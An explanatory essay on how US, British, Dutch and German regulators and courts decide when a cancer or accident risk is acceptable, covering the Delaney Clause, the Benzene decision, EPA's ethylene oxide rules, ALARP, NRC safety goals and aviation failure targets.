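The clause still binds the FDA for colours, and in January 2025 the agency used it to ban a dye that it considered safe. Red No. 3 gives sweets, cakes and some medicines a cherry-red colour. At high doses it causes thyroid tumours in male rats. Because of these tumours, the FDA ended the dye's use in cosmetics in 1990, but it left its older approval for food in place. Public Citizen and other organisations petitioned the FDA in 2022 to end the food uses too.

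The FDA explained its decision in *Color Additive Petition From Center for Science in the Public Interest* (2025). The dye raises levels of a hormone that stimulates the thyroid, and rodents are much more sensitive to this effect than people are. Researchers found no tumours in mice, gerbils, dogs or female rats. The heaviest consumers take in about 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, while a daily dose of 35.8 milligrams per kilogram had no relevant effect on rats. The FDA describes this as a 210-fold margin, although its own figures give about 143. Either margin exceeds the usual safety factor of 100. The FDA concluded that the dye met the ordinary standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm", but it still had to withdraw approval "as a matter of law".

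The FDA (2025) said that the available science did not support claims that Red No. 3 puts people at risk. It had calculated a tiny probability of cancer in humans for Orange No. 17, a dye in the 1987 case, but it thought the rats' tumours from Red No. 3 had little bearing on humans at all. The 1987 court had declined to decide whether the clause covers a dye that causes tumours only indirectly, through the thyroid, because the FDA was still studying that question for Red No. 3. In 2025 the FDA concluded that the clause does not distinguish between direct and indirect causes.

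Food manufacturers have until 15 January 2027 to stop using the dye, though the FDA has encouraged them to stop sooner. Makers of ingested drugs have until 18 January 2028. Micro-Tracers, a company that uses the dye to check that medicated animal feed is evenly mixed, filed an objection that automatically suspended the ban. *FDA Denies Request for Public Hearing on Repeal of Authorizations*, a post on the law-firm blog The Daily Intake, reports that the FDA rejected the objection and confirmed both dates.

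California has passed a law banning Red No. 3 in food, as the law firm Covington notes. In Congress, H.R. 4858 would declare several food dyes unsafe from 1 January 2027, including Red No. 3 and the more common Red No. 40, according to the bill-tracking site Congress Docket. A House draft of April 2026, the *FDA Review and Evaluation for Safe, Healthy and Affordable Foods Act* (2026), would take common food ingredients out of the definition of "food additive". The 1958 Delaney Clause applies only to food additives, so its ban on carcinogens would no longer cover those ingredients unless the bill included a separate ban, though the clause for colours would remain.

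### An absolute rule or an exception?

One argument for an absolute rule is that nobody can check a risk estimate of one in nine million. The FDA's experience with residues showed that the choice of model can change the permitted dose by a factor of 40. An error of that size would not have pushed Orange No. 17 over the one-in-a-million cutoff, because its estimated risk was 19,000 times lower, but it could have pushed Red No. 19 over, because its estimated risk was only nine times lower. The panel's choice of model weakens this argument, because the panel thought the model would either match the true risk at low doses or exaggerate it.

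A second argument, from Turner, is that who decides matters as much as the level of risk, since a legislature that bans a class of substances leaves regulators less room to give way to industry. The FDA's conduct in 1987 gives this some support. After finding that both dyes induced cancer in animals, the agency redefined those words when the finding became inconvenient.

But a rule that ignores the size of a risk covers more substances as testing improves. By the cosmetics industry's count, scientists knew of four human carcinogens in 1958. Twenty years later they knew of 37, and of more than 500 substances that caused cancer in animals. Merrill adds that many carcinogens occur naturally in food, so removing a tiny amount of a synthetic one may barely change a person's exposure. The rule can also lead manufacturers to use worse substitutes, which no one in Congress seems to have considered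 in 1960.

Williams answered that Congress could step in when such problems arose. It has done so when a rule threatened something that many people wanted or a large industry needed. It suspended the FDA's proposed ban on saccharin in 1977 and exempted pesticides in 1996 and farms in 2018, but it did not intervene for Orange No. 17. Congress is therefore a reasonable safeguard against expensive mistakes, but it is unlikely to correct small ones, such as a switch to a slightly more dangerous dye that nobody notices.

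An absolute ban is much easier to defend for products like rouge, where losing one colour matters little, than for a food supply full of natural carcinogens. The 1996 Act meets both Turner's concern and the FDA's, because Congress chose the standard and indicated a number, and EPA only has to apply it. Congress could do the same for colours, and the case of Red No. 3 is a good reason to do so.

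## How do US regulators decide that a cancer risk is acceptable?

Most US laws on carcinogens are less rigid than the Delaney Clause. They require an agency to make workplaces or air safe but don't set a numerical risk limit, so the agency has to decide how large a cancer risk to accept. US agencies have settled on figures between one in a thousand and one in a million. The reasoning behind most of these figures comes from two court decisions, on benzene in 1980 and vinyl chloride in 1987.

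### The Benzene decision

Benzene is in petrol and many solvents, and workers who breathe a lot of it are more likely to get leukaemia. From 1971 OSHA limited it to ten parts per million in workplace air, and in 1978 it cut the limit to one. OSHA had not found that ten parts per million caused leukaemia, but its policy on carcinogens did not require it to. OSHA presumed that no dose of a carcinogen was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and set each limit as low as industry could feasibly go.

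The Supreme Court threw out OSHA's new benzene limit in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), which lawyers call the Benzene decision. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", and that before OSHA sets a standard, it must find that workplaces pose a "significant risk" which the standard would reduce. Three other justices accepted this reading. Justice William Rehnquist cast the fifth vote against the limit because he thought Congress had left OSHA a choice that Congress should have made itself. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote for the four dissenters that the Occupational Safety and Health Act did not require a finding of significant risk, and that workers would now bear the burden of scientific uncertainty.

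Stevens illustrated "significant" with two examples. If a drink of chlorinated water carries a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer, the risk is clearly not significant. If regularly breathing petrol vapour that is 2% benzene carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a reasonable person "might well consider the risk significant". Only two other justices joined this part of the opinion.

The one-in-a-billion figure is the risk from a single drink of water, while the one-in-a-thousand figure is the risk from regular exposure. Someone who has five drinks of water a day for 70 years has about 128,000 drinks. At one in a billion each, the total risk is about one in 7,800, or roughly an eighth of one in a thousand. An agency that takes the examples literally therefore has less discretion than the millionfold difference between the two figures suggests.

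OSHA has to show that a significant risk is more likely than not, but Stevens said this requirement is not a "mathematical straitjacket". The agency may make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists support them. It can also require medical tests for workers exposed below the limit, and tighten the limit if the tests show harm.

OSHA lost because it had not made the required finding, though the risk may well have been large enough to support one. An industry witness had estimated that benzene at current levels would kill at most two of about 30,000 workers every six years. Over a 45-year working life, that comes to at most 15 deaths, or one in 2,000 workers. Even the industry's estimate was therefore half the risk that Stevens gave as an example of one that might be significant.

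### One in a thousand over a working life

OSHA responded by estimating risks in numbers. For its second benzene standard, in 1987, it calculated that 45 years of exposure to ten parts per million would cause 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, and that one part per million would cause ten. It then set the same limit of one part per million that the Court had rejected. In this and other rules, OSHA used a risk of one in a thousand over a working life as a benchmark for significance. The figure came from Stevens's example, which he had not offered as a rule.

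OSHA may regulate a risk that exceeds the benchmark, but the benchmark does not determine how low the limit must be. The Act requires the lowest feasible limit, and in 1981 the Supreme Court held that OSHA need not show that the benefits outweigh the costs. The remaining risk can exceed one in a thousand when industry cannot feasibly reduce exposure further, as with benzene.

According to a National Academies report, the usual reason for accepting higher risks at work is that workers get something in return, such as income, and some studies have found that pay rises with the risk of the job. This argument is weak for cancer because workers can't bargain over a risk they don't know about, and in 1978 even OSHA had no estimate of the risk from benzene.

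Feasibility is a better reason for accepting risks above one in a million. If ten workers in 1,000 die at one part per million, linear extrapolation gives a one-in-a-million risk at 0.1 parts per billion. Outdoor air in the United States contained at least a few parts per billion at the time, so a factory would have needed cleaner air than the air outside. Feasibility doesn't justify one in a thousand in particular, though. Since 2017, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health has started from one in 10,000 when it recommends limits for carcinogens.

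### The vinyl chloride judgment

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required EPA to limit hazardous air pollutants to a level that gives "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". If no dose of a carcinogen is safe, this seems to require zero emissions, which would have closed much of the plastics industry. Vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC, causes a rare liver cancer. In 1976 EPA required vinyl chloride makers to use the best available controls, and in 1985 it dropped a plan to go further, citing cost and feasibility. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued.

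In *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected both sides' positions. Judge Robert Bork's opinion relied on the Benzene decision to hold that "safe" does not require zero emissions. It also held that EPA could not use cost to decide what was safe, and that the agency had broken the law by never determining what level of risk was acceptable.

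Bork divided the decision into two steps. EPA must first decide what risk is acceptable, looking only at health. It may then require further reductions to provide the "ample margin", and at that step it can consider cost and feasibility. The court did not say what level of risk is acceptable.

### The 1989 benzene standard

In 1988 EPA asked the public to comment on four ways of deciding whether a cancer risk was acceptable, using benzene emissions as the test case. It could judge each industry separately, cap the expected number of cancers at one a year for each type of plant, limit the risk to the most exposed person to one in 10,000, or limit that risk to one in a million. The rule it issued in September 1989 combined several of these approaches.

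At the first step, EPA presumes that a risk is acceptable if it is no higher than about one in 10,000 for the most exposed person. This is someone who spends 70 years breathing the highest concentration found where people are likely to live. EPA does not consider cost at this step. At the second step, EPA tries to bring as many people as possible below a risk of one in a million, and considers cost and feasibility.

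EPA described the ceiling of one in 10,000 as a presumption because it also wanted to consider how many people a plant exposes and how uncertain the risk estimate is. In the same rule, it accepted a risk of about two in 10,000 for plants that recover chemicals from coke ovens. EPA had compared everyday risks before choosing the ceiling, since Bork had told it to ask which risks are acceptable "in the world in which we live". Such comparisons can't produce a precise limit, because people accept some everyday risks far larger than one in 10,000 and object to others far smaller.

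Congress wrote this approach into the Clean Air Act in 1990. EPA first sets standards based on what technology can achieve, then within eight years reviews the cancer risk that remains, which the Act calls "residual risk". If that risk is above one in a million, EPA must consider a stricter standard. Environmental groups argued that EPA had to bring the risk down to one in a million, but the same appeals court disagreed in 2008. A plant can therefore lawfully expose a neighbour to a cancer risk of one in 10,000, which is 100 times higher.

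### Waste sites and warning labels

EPA uses the same two numbers for Superfund, its programme for cleaning up abandoned waste sites. Under regulations from 1990, a lifetime cancer risk between one in 10,000 and one in a million is acceptable. One in a million is the "point of departure", meaning that officials start there when they choose a clean-up goal and need a reason to accept a higher risk. Under a 1991 EPA directive, a site generally needs no action on account of cancer if its total cancer risk is below one in 10,000.

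Suppose the soil at a disused factory contains 50 milligrams of a carcinogen per kilogram, and someone may build houses there. In its standard calculation, EPA assumes that a resident spends 350 days a year on the site for 26 years. For the first six years the resident is a child who weighs 15 kilograms and swallows 200 milligrams of soil a day, and for the next 20 an adult who weighs 80 kilograms and swallows 100. The child takes in 0.01 milligrams of the chemical a day and the adult 0.005. Averaged over a 70-year life, the dose is about 0.000072 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day.

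The chemical's potency is its "slope factor", an upper-bound estimate of the lifetime risk added by each milligram per kilogram per day. If the slope factor is 2, then

risk = average daily dose × slope factor = 0.000072 × 2 = 0.000144,

or 144 in a million. This is above one in 10,000, so EPA would normally require a clean-up. The starting goal is the concentration that gives one in a million, which is 0.35 milligrams per kilogram. If digging out that much soil were very expensive, officials could choose 3.5 milligrams, for a risk of ten in a million, or in principle anything up to 35.

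A neighbouring plot with 30 milligrams per kilogram would pose a risk of 86 in a million, and EPA would generally leave it alone. After cleanup, the dirtier plot could end up nearly a hundred times cleaner than its neighbour, leaving the family on the untouched plot with the larger risk. This makes some sense because starting excavation has a large fixed cost, while removing more soil once it is under way may cost little.

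California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, requires a business to warn people before exposing them to a listed carcinogen, unless it can show that the lifetime cancer risk is no higher than one in 100,000. For consumer products, the state calculates the risk to an average user, whereas EPA uses a heavily exposed person, so the state's figure is less strict than it looks. Exceeding the limit also has a much milder consequence, because the business can keep selling the product with a warning label. Printing a label is often cheaper than proving that none is needed, so a labeled product may still pose a risk below one in 100,000.

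### What agencies did before these rules

*Cancer Risk Management* (Travis, Richter, Crouch and colleagues, 1987) examined 132 decisions that federal agencies made about carcinogens from 1976 to 1985, and compared each agency's estimate of the risk with whether it had regulated.

When few people were exposed, agencies almost always acted on individual lifetime risks above about four in 1,000, and never on risks below one in 10,000. When a hazard reached the whole US population, they almost always acted on risks above three in 10,000, and never on risks below one in a million. Between these levels, agencies regulated only when saving a life cost less than about $2 million.

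Agencies therefore took account of the number of people exposed, but far less than if they had simply counted deaths. A one-in-a-million risk to all 240 million Americans of the time would have been expected to cause 240 cancers, and a one-in-10,000 risk to 1,000 people would have been expected to cause 0.1. Officials treated both risks as the level below which they need not act, although the first would cause 2,400 times as many cancers.

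The study shows a pattern in the decisions, but it doesn't show that officials had these thresholds in mind. It also leaves out hazards that no agency assessed. Still, the pattern suggests that EPA's two numbers of 1989 were close to existing practice. The bigger change was at the first step, where EPA could no longer excuse a high risk because reducing it would be expensive.

### Ethylene oxide, 2024 to 2026

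Ethylene oxide is a gas that sterilises about half of all medical devices in the United States, including many that heat would damage. It also causes cancer. EPA reviewed the residual risk from commercial sterilisers in 2006 and found it acceptable. In 2016 the agency completed a new assessment that put the gas's cancer potency about 60 times higher than the figure used in 2006.

EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2024) reported a second review, covering 88 plants. The table shows the estimated risks before and after the new rule. The middle column assumes every plant emits as much as the old rules allowed.

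| | Before, actual emissions | Before, allowed emissions | After the 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest individual lifetime risk | 6,000 in a million | 8,000 in a million | 100 in a million |
| People above 100 in a million | 19,000 | 260,000 | 0 |
| People at or above one in a million | 8.5 million | 62 million | 0.7 to 1.4 million |
| Expected cancers per year | 0.9 | 8 | 0.1 to 0.2 |

The highest risk, 6,000 in a million, was 60 times the ceiling of 100 in a million (one in 10,000), and EPA found it unacceptable. The new estimate of the gas's potency was also 60 times the old one, so under the old estimate the worst plant would have been at the ceiling. The finding therefore depended on new science about the gas, and not necessarily on any increase in the plants' emissions.

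The old rule required most plants to remove 99% of the gas vented from their sterilisation chambers. EPA calculated how much each size of plant would have to remove so that those vents no longer pushed anyone's risk above the ceiling of 100 in a million. It arrived at 99.8% for small plants, 99.9% for medium ones and 99.99% for those using at least 30 tons a year. When setting the technology-based standard for existing plants, EPA had also considered but rejected making them capture 80% of the gas that seeps out of products after treatment. Once it had found the risk unacceptable, it imposed the 80% cut on plants using between four and 20 tons a year, "without considering costs".

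The rule as a whole would cost $74 million a year. At actual emission levels, it would prevent 0.7 or 0.8 cancers a year, at a cost of about $100 million each. If plants emitted all that the old rules allowed, the cost per cancer prevented would be under $10 million. An agency that looked only at the expected number of cancers would probably have spent the money elsewhere. The ceiling protects the few people who live next to the worst plants, some of whom faced a risk of six in 1,000. A cost test might have left them unprotected because there are so few of them.

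EPA did not require plants to reduce cancer risk to one in a million, and up to 1.4 million people would still face a risk at or above that level.

In March 2026, under a new administration, EPA proposed to repeal the risk-based part of the rule. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026) gives two reasons, the first of which is legal. The Act requires EPA to review technology at least every eight years, but mentions only one review of residual risk, due within eight years. In 2024, EPA argued that nothing in the Act forbids a second one. It now says that Congress would have provided for repeated risk reviews if it had wanted them, and cites *Loper Bright* for the principle that a statute has a single best meaning.

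The second reason is that the 2016 potency estimate is uncertain. EPA notes that a different statistical model could have halved it, and that using the central estimate instead of the upper bound could have cut it to a third. Together, the two changes could have made it up to five times lower. That would not have changed the result in 2024, because a fifth of 6,000 in a million is 1,200 in a million, still 12 times the ceiling. Newer studies might justify a larger correction, and EPA has asked for them. In 2024 the appeals court in Washington upheld the agency's use of the same estimate in a rule for chemical plants.

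In a fact sheet on the proposal, EPA (2026) also blames the 2024 rule for a "critical medical supply chain issue", and says sterilisers treat 20 billion devices a year with the gas. In 2024 the agency had expected no harm to the device supply, after consulting the FDA and giving plants more time to comply. The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, calls the proposal "irretrievably flawed" on legal and health grounds in its *EPN Comments on EtO NESHAP Reconsideration* (2026).

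The proposal would keep the technology-based standards. The largest plants would have to remove 99.9% of the gas from their chamber vents instead of 99.99%, which would let them release ten times as much gas from those vents. In July 2025, President Trump exempted many plants for two years beyond the rule's deadlines. EPA does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026.

EPA has not proposed changing the ceiling or the two-step test, but its legal argument would limit how often it can apply them. The statute's text gives the argument some support, since Congress called for repeated reviews of technology but not of risk. The argument is harder to reconcile with the purpose of the test. If EPA is right, an industry that passes its one risk review keeps its finding of acceptable risk even if scientists later discover that its emissions are 60 times as dangerous as previously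 thought. EPA could still tighten the standards in a technology review, but there it may consider cost, which Bork's first step was meant to exclude.

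## How do nuclear, industrial and aviation regulators set tolerable risk?

British safety regulators use a scheme similar to EPA's, with a ceiling on risk and a much lower level at which inspectors stop pressing for improvements. Between those levels, a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost becomes excessive. The Netherlands writes a single number into law. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses numbers as goals, and aviation authorities use them to guide design.

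### Three regions of risk

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, first developed its tolerable risk framework for nuclear power. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended in 1987 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1992) explained HSE's figures for nuclear power, and *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) set out the framework for all industries.

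HSE divides risks into three regions. In all but exceptional cases, a company must reduce an unacceptable risk or stop the activity. People put up with a tolerable risk for a benefit such as a job or electricity, provided the company assesses the risk properly, keeps it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) and reviews it from time to time. A broadly acceptable risk is one that most people would treat as trivial in daily life.

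Each boundary is an annual risk of death for one person. For workers, the unacceptable region starts at one in 1,000, which HSE found was about the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, ran higher risks. HSE set the limit for the public lower, at one in 10,000, because neighbours of a plant have no choice about the risk and some are especially vulnerable. That limit happened to equal the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. The broadly acceptable region starts at one in a million for both groups. This is roughly the risk of being electrocuted at home, which HSE said "does not worry us or cause us to alter our ordinary behaviour".

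These limits look much looser than the American ones for cancer. A worker who runs a risk of one in 1,000 every year for 45 years has a 4.4% chance of dying from it, about 44 times OSHA's benchmark. A neighbour who runs a risk of one in 10,000 every year for 70 years has a chance of about 0.7%, or 70 times EPA's usual ceiling. The comparison is a little unfair, since the British figures include fatal accidents and the American ones cover only cancer.

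HSE admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000 the death rate was one in 21,438 in construction and one in 12,984 in farming, forestry and fishing (not counting sea fishing). This is unsurprising, because HSE based the workers' limit on the highest risks that large groups already ran. The limit therefore reflects custom and gives no independent reason to think the custom was right. HSE calls its figures guidelines and has departed from them. After the inquiry into the Hinkley Point C reactor, it adopted a stricter benchmark of one in 100,000 for the public near new nuclear stations, partly because designers could achieve it.

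In 1992 HSE suggested that below a risk of one in a million it would be unreasonable to consider improvements that cost money. By 2001 its position was that companies below this level must still make any improvement that is reasonably practicable. The threshold saves inspectors' time but leaves the company's legal duty in place, so it is a weaker kind of de minimis test than the FDA's.

### ALARP and gross disproportion

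The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a man named Edwards who was killed when a section of underground roadway collapsed on him. The law required mine owners to secure every such roadway unless doing so was not reasonably practicable. The Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable* recounts that the National Coal Board argued that shoring it up would have cost too much. Lord Justice Asquith said that an owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and must prove a "gross disproportion" between them to escape liability. The Board failed to prove this, and Edwards's widow won.

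In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a safety measure goes ahead only if it is worth more than it costs. Under ALARP, a company must adopt the measure unless the cost is grossly larger than the benefit. Most companies never do the calculation, because HSE usually accepts that a company following established good practice has done enough. The calculation matters mainly for major hazards and new technologies.

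Pipeline operators have a guide to the calculation, UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), which includes examples with invented figures. In one, a pipeline through a suburb causes an expected 0.000441 casualties a year. Laying protective slabs over 100 metres of it would cut this to 0.000077. The slabs cost £125,000, or £3,125 a year over 40 years, so

cost per casualty prevented = £3,125 ÷ (0.000441 − 0.000077) ≈ £8.6 million.

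UKOPA values preventing a death at £2.5 million. At that value, the slabs cost 3.4 times their benefit, and an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject them. But UKOPA recommends treating a cost as grossly disproportionate only when it reaches about ten times the benefit, so the operator must lay the slabs or reduce the risk another way, such as with more frequent patrols. In a rural example, replacing 300 metres of pipe with thicker pipe costs 25 times the benefit, so the operator can refuse. Slabs for the rural pipeline cost 10.1 times the benefit, which UKOPA calls borderline.

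This last result depends on whether future benefits are discounted. UKOPA spreads the cost evenly over 40 years without discounting, although HSE recommends discounting future safety benefits at an effective rate of 1.5% a year. At that rate, the benefit shrinks by a quarter and the ratio rises to 13.5, which is no longer borderline.

The factor of ten is also only a convention. The courts have not said what ratio counts as gross, and HSE has no formula. Its nuclear inspectors have used a factor of two for low risks to the public, up to three for risks to workers, and ten for high risks to the public. With a factor of two, the operator could leave the suburban pipeline without slabs.

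HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, written for its own staff, gives the simpler example of spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people, which it calls "obviously proportionate". That is true only if the explosion is likely enough. At £2.5 million each, 150 lives are worth £375 million. Even if the company had to spend up to ten times the expected benefit, it would have to spend the £1 million only if that reduced the chance of the explosion by at least one in 3,750. Under ALARP, a company may therefore not have to guard against a remote accident, even without a probability cutoff, because a small probability makes the benefit small.

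### The argument over reform

ONR converts HSE's risk of one in a million a year into a radiation dose. On the linear no-threshold model, a sievert adds 5% to a person's risk of fatal cancer, so one in a million corresponds to 0.02 millisieverts (2 millirem). The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural and medical sources. ONR's inspectors are supposed to stop pressing for reductions at 0.02 millisieverts a year. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), which the government commissioned, companies and inspectors treat this level as a target. The designers of one proposed reactor added expensive air filters that cut the dose from its emissions by a ten-thousandth of the legal limit. If this means the public limit of one millisievert a year, the filters reduced the most exposed neighbour's risk of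 fatal cancer by about one in 200 million a year.

The taskforce wants regulators to presume that a broadly acceptable risk already satisfies ALARP, which would bring the one-in-a-million level much closer to a true de minimis threshold. It also wants to replace the gross disproportion test with one of plain proportionality, a change that has some judicial support. The Supreme Court judge Lord Mance called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute, in a case that Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health safety risk* identifies as *Quantum v Baker*. Lawyers disagree about whether that remark binds other courts.

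The taskforce's case studies show that the system sometimes demands far too much, though they can't show how often. The government has accepted all of the taskforce's recommendations and expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*. But *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that by late September only ten of the 47 recommendations had progressed significantly, and the new definitions of tolerable risk were over 90 days late. ONR planned to publish its revised safety principles in December 2026.

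### The Dutch limit

Dutch law sets a maximum risk of death of one in a million a year for homes, schools and hospitals near sites that handle dangerous substances. A 2004 decree made this limit binding, and it has been part of the Environment and Planning Act since January 2024. The law defines the risk as the yearly chance that an accident at the site would kill someone who stood unprotected at a given spot all the time. Planners draw a line on the map through all the points where this chance is one in a million, and nobody may build homes inside it.

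Dutch officials derived the figure of one in a million a year in the 1980s from the lowest death rate of any age group, about one in 10,000 a year for children aged 10 to 14. They decided that an industrial site should add no more than 1% to that rate. HSE, by contrast, had asked which risks people ignore in practice.

Britain tolerates a risk of 50 in a million a year to a family already living beside a chemical plant if reducing it further would be grossly expensive. In the Netherlands the same risk is illegal, whatever it would cost to remove. The countries differ less over new housing. British councils decide whether to allow it, but HSE advises them against most housing where the risk exceeds ten in a million, raises no objection below one in a million, and looks more closely at cases in between.

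A binding limit gives neighbours a right they can enforce, and lets developers know exactly where they may build. But the boundary depends heavily on an uncertain calculation, and a different model of how a gas cloud spreads can move it by a street or two. The Dutch government therefore prescribes the software, which makes the boundary consistent from one site to the next but not necessarily accurate.

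### The American safety goals

The NRC adopted its safety goals in 1986, seven years after the Three Mile Island accident. One goal, as Adler notes, is that an average person living near a plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. "Near" means within a mile of the site boundary. Accidents of all kinds killed about five in 10,000 Americans a year, so the limit was about one in two million a year. A second goal limits the risk of fatal cancer from the plant, for people within ten miles, to 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes, or about two in a million a year.

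Comparing reactors with other dangers makes the goals easy to explain. But it also means that if American roads became more dangerous, the permitted risk from reactors would rise, even though people living near one would have no more reason to accept it.

Checking a plant directly against these goals requires modelling the weather, the evacuation and the health effects of an accident, so the NRC also uses targets that are easier to calculate. Damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large release of radioactivity less than once in a million years. The NRC adopted these figures as guides to its own policy, and a plant doesn't lose its licence simply by exceeding them, although *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan) describes them as requirements for operators. France uses a figure of one in 100,000 for core damage.

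A fleet of 100 reactors that only just met the American targets would have a core-damage accident about once a century and a large release about once every 10,000 years. The containment building and other defences would therefore have to prevent a large release in 99 out of 100 core-damage accidents. The reliability of such estimates depends partly on which earthquakes and floods they include.

### "Below regulatory concern"

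In July 1990 the NRC tried to introduce a true de minimis level for radiation. Its "below regulatory concern" policy would have let it exempt waste, recycled materials and consumer products from control if they gave nobody more than ten millirem a year. The limit for products in wide use was one millirem, and the policy capped the total dose to the population. By the NRC's current estimates, ten millirem a year for life adds about 350 in a million to a person's risk of dying of cancer. That is 3.5 times the risk ceiling EPA had set for air pollutants ten months earlier.

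The policy met fierce opposition, much of it from people who feared that radioactive waste would end up in ordinary landfills. The NRC suspended it in 1991, Congress revoked it in the Energy Policy Act of 1992, and the NRC formally withdrew it in 1993. The policy's defeat was political and did not resolve whether ten millirem is dangerous.

A similar idea has returned in the July 2026 proposal, which would let plants stop reducing doses once they fall below 25 millirem a year. The proposal follows a May 2025 executive order that required the NRC to reconsider its radiation standards and to finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026. The 25 millirem threshold is 2.5 times the limit in the 1990 policy and 12.5 times the level at which British inspectors are supposed to stop seeking reductions. The proposal is more modest in one respect, because a plant would still need a licence and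 have to obey the public limit of 100 millirem, whereas the 1990 policy could have released materials from control altogether.

The proposal would also let some workers receive higher doses in special circumstances, as Brumfiel (2026) reports in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Brumfiel that keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable "was a fair idea", but that in practice it forced companies to take ever stricter precautions. The British taskforce makes the same complaint about ALARP. The rule was still a proposal at the end of August 2026. It covers doses from normal operation, while the 1986 safety goals concern accidents.

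### One in a billion per flight hour

Aviation authorities got their limit of one in a billion from a short calculation, which they publish in their guidance on aircraft systems. Past experience suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes. Failures of the aircraft's systems, such as its hydraulics or flight controls, caused about a tenth of these accidents. The authorities decided that new designs should do no worse, which gave the target of one in ten million per hour for all systems together. They then divided it among the 100 catastrophic failures they had assumed:

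(1 in 1,000,000) × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000.

Only the accident rate comes directly from observation. The tenth is a rough share and the 100 is a guess, so an aircraft with 200 such failures, each exactly at the limit, would have twice the overall target risk. The authorities wanted new aircraft to be at least as safe as old ones and did not ask what risk passengers would accept.

The guidance calls a failure at this level "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to happen during the life of all aircraft of one type. If 5,000 airliners of one type each fly 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 300 million hours. The expected number of crashes from one such kind of failure is then 0.3, which roughly fits the description, but for 100 different kinds of failure at the limit it is 30.

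A common objection is that nobody can verify such a small probability by testing. To show with 99% confidence that a failure occurs less than once in a billion hours, a manufacturer would need about 4.6 billion hours without one, or 525,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. Mantel and Bryan's figure of 460 million mice comes from the same calculation. Airlines fly roughly 100 million hours a year, so regulators can check the overall target of one in ten million against experience, but they can't check the limit for each failure before the aircraft enters service.

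Defenders of the limit reply that its main use is to make engineers provide backups, since no single component can plausibly achieve a failure rate of one in a billion per hour. If three independent systems can do the same job and each fails once in 1,000 hours, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is one in a billion, and the manufacturer can test each system's failure rate in about 4,600 hours. HSE used similar reasoning for reactors in 1992. If the main water pumps fail once in 100 years and the shutdown system fails once in 100,000 attempts, they fail together about once in ten million years, which HSE judged remote enough.

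This multiplication works only if the failures are independent. If one system failure in 10,000 came from a shared cause that disabled all three, such as a fire or a maintenance error, the aircraft would lose all three about once in ten million hours, 100 times the permitted rate. Software is a particular problem because three computers running the same program will make the same mistake. Writing separate programs doesn't fully solve this. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written independently to the same specification, and found that they failed on the same inputs much more often than expected by chance. Aviation authorities therefore prescribe how carefully developers must write and check software, instead of asking for a failure probability.

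The one-in-a-billion limit is still useful, as long as nobody mistakes the figure for a measurement. To justify it, an engineer must look for single points of failure and shared causes, which helps even if the final number is wrong by a factor of ten. But the limit works only if engineers recognise which failures are catastrophic. In 2018 and 2019, flight-control software that relied on one sensor at a time pushed down the noses of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, and 346 people died. Boeing had rated a malfunction of that software as less than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would quickly correct it, so it never had to show that the malfunction met the one-in-a-billion limit.

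## What does German constitutional law require before a remote danger may be accepted?

Under German constitutional law, the state may allow an activity that could cause a catastrophe only if the best current science practically rules that catastrophe out. Judges have drawn this requirement from the state's constitutional duty to protect life, and it sets no numerical limit. Lawyers call the remaining uncertainty "residual risk", and everyone must accept it. (The US Clean Air Act uses the term in a different sense.) The Federal Constitutional Court developed the doctrine in a 1978 case about a nuclear reactor and applied it in 2010 to a claim that a physics experiment might destroy the Earth.

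### The Kalkar reactor

In December 1972 the authorities issued the first construction permit for a fast breeder, a reactor designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it uses, at Kalkar in north-west Germany. The owner of a farm less than a mile away sued. Under the Atomic Energy Act, an operator could get a licence only by taking "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". A regional appeals court thought parliament should have written more specific rules for such a dangerous technology, and referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

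In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Constitutional Court upheld the Act. It agreed that only parliament could decide whether Germany should use nuclear power, because the choice affected every citizen's life and freedom. But it held that parliament had done so by passing the Act, and didn't also have to specify how much risk was acceptable.

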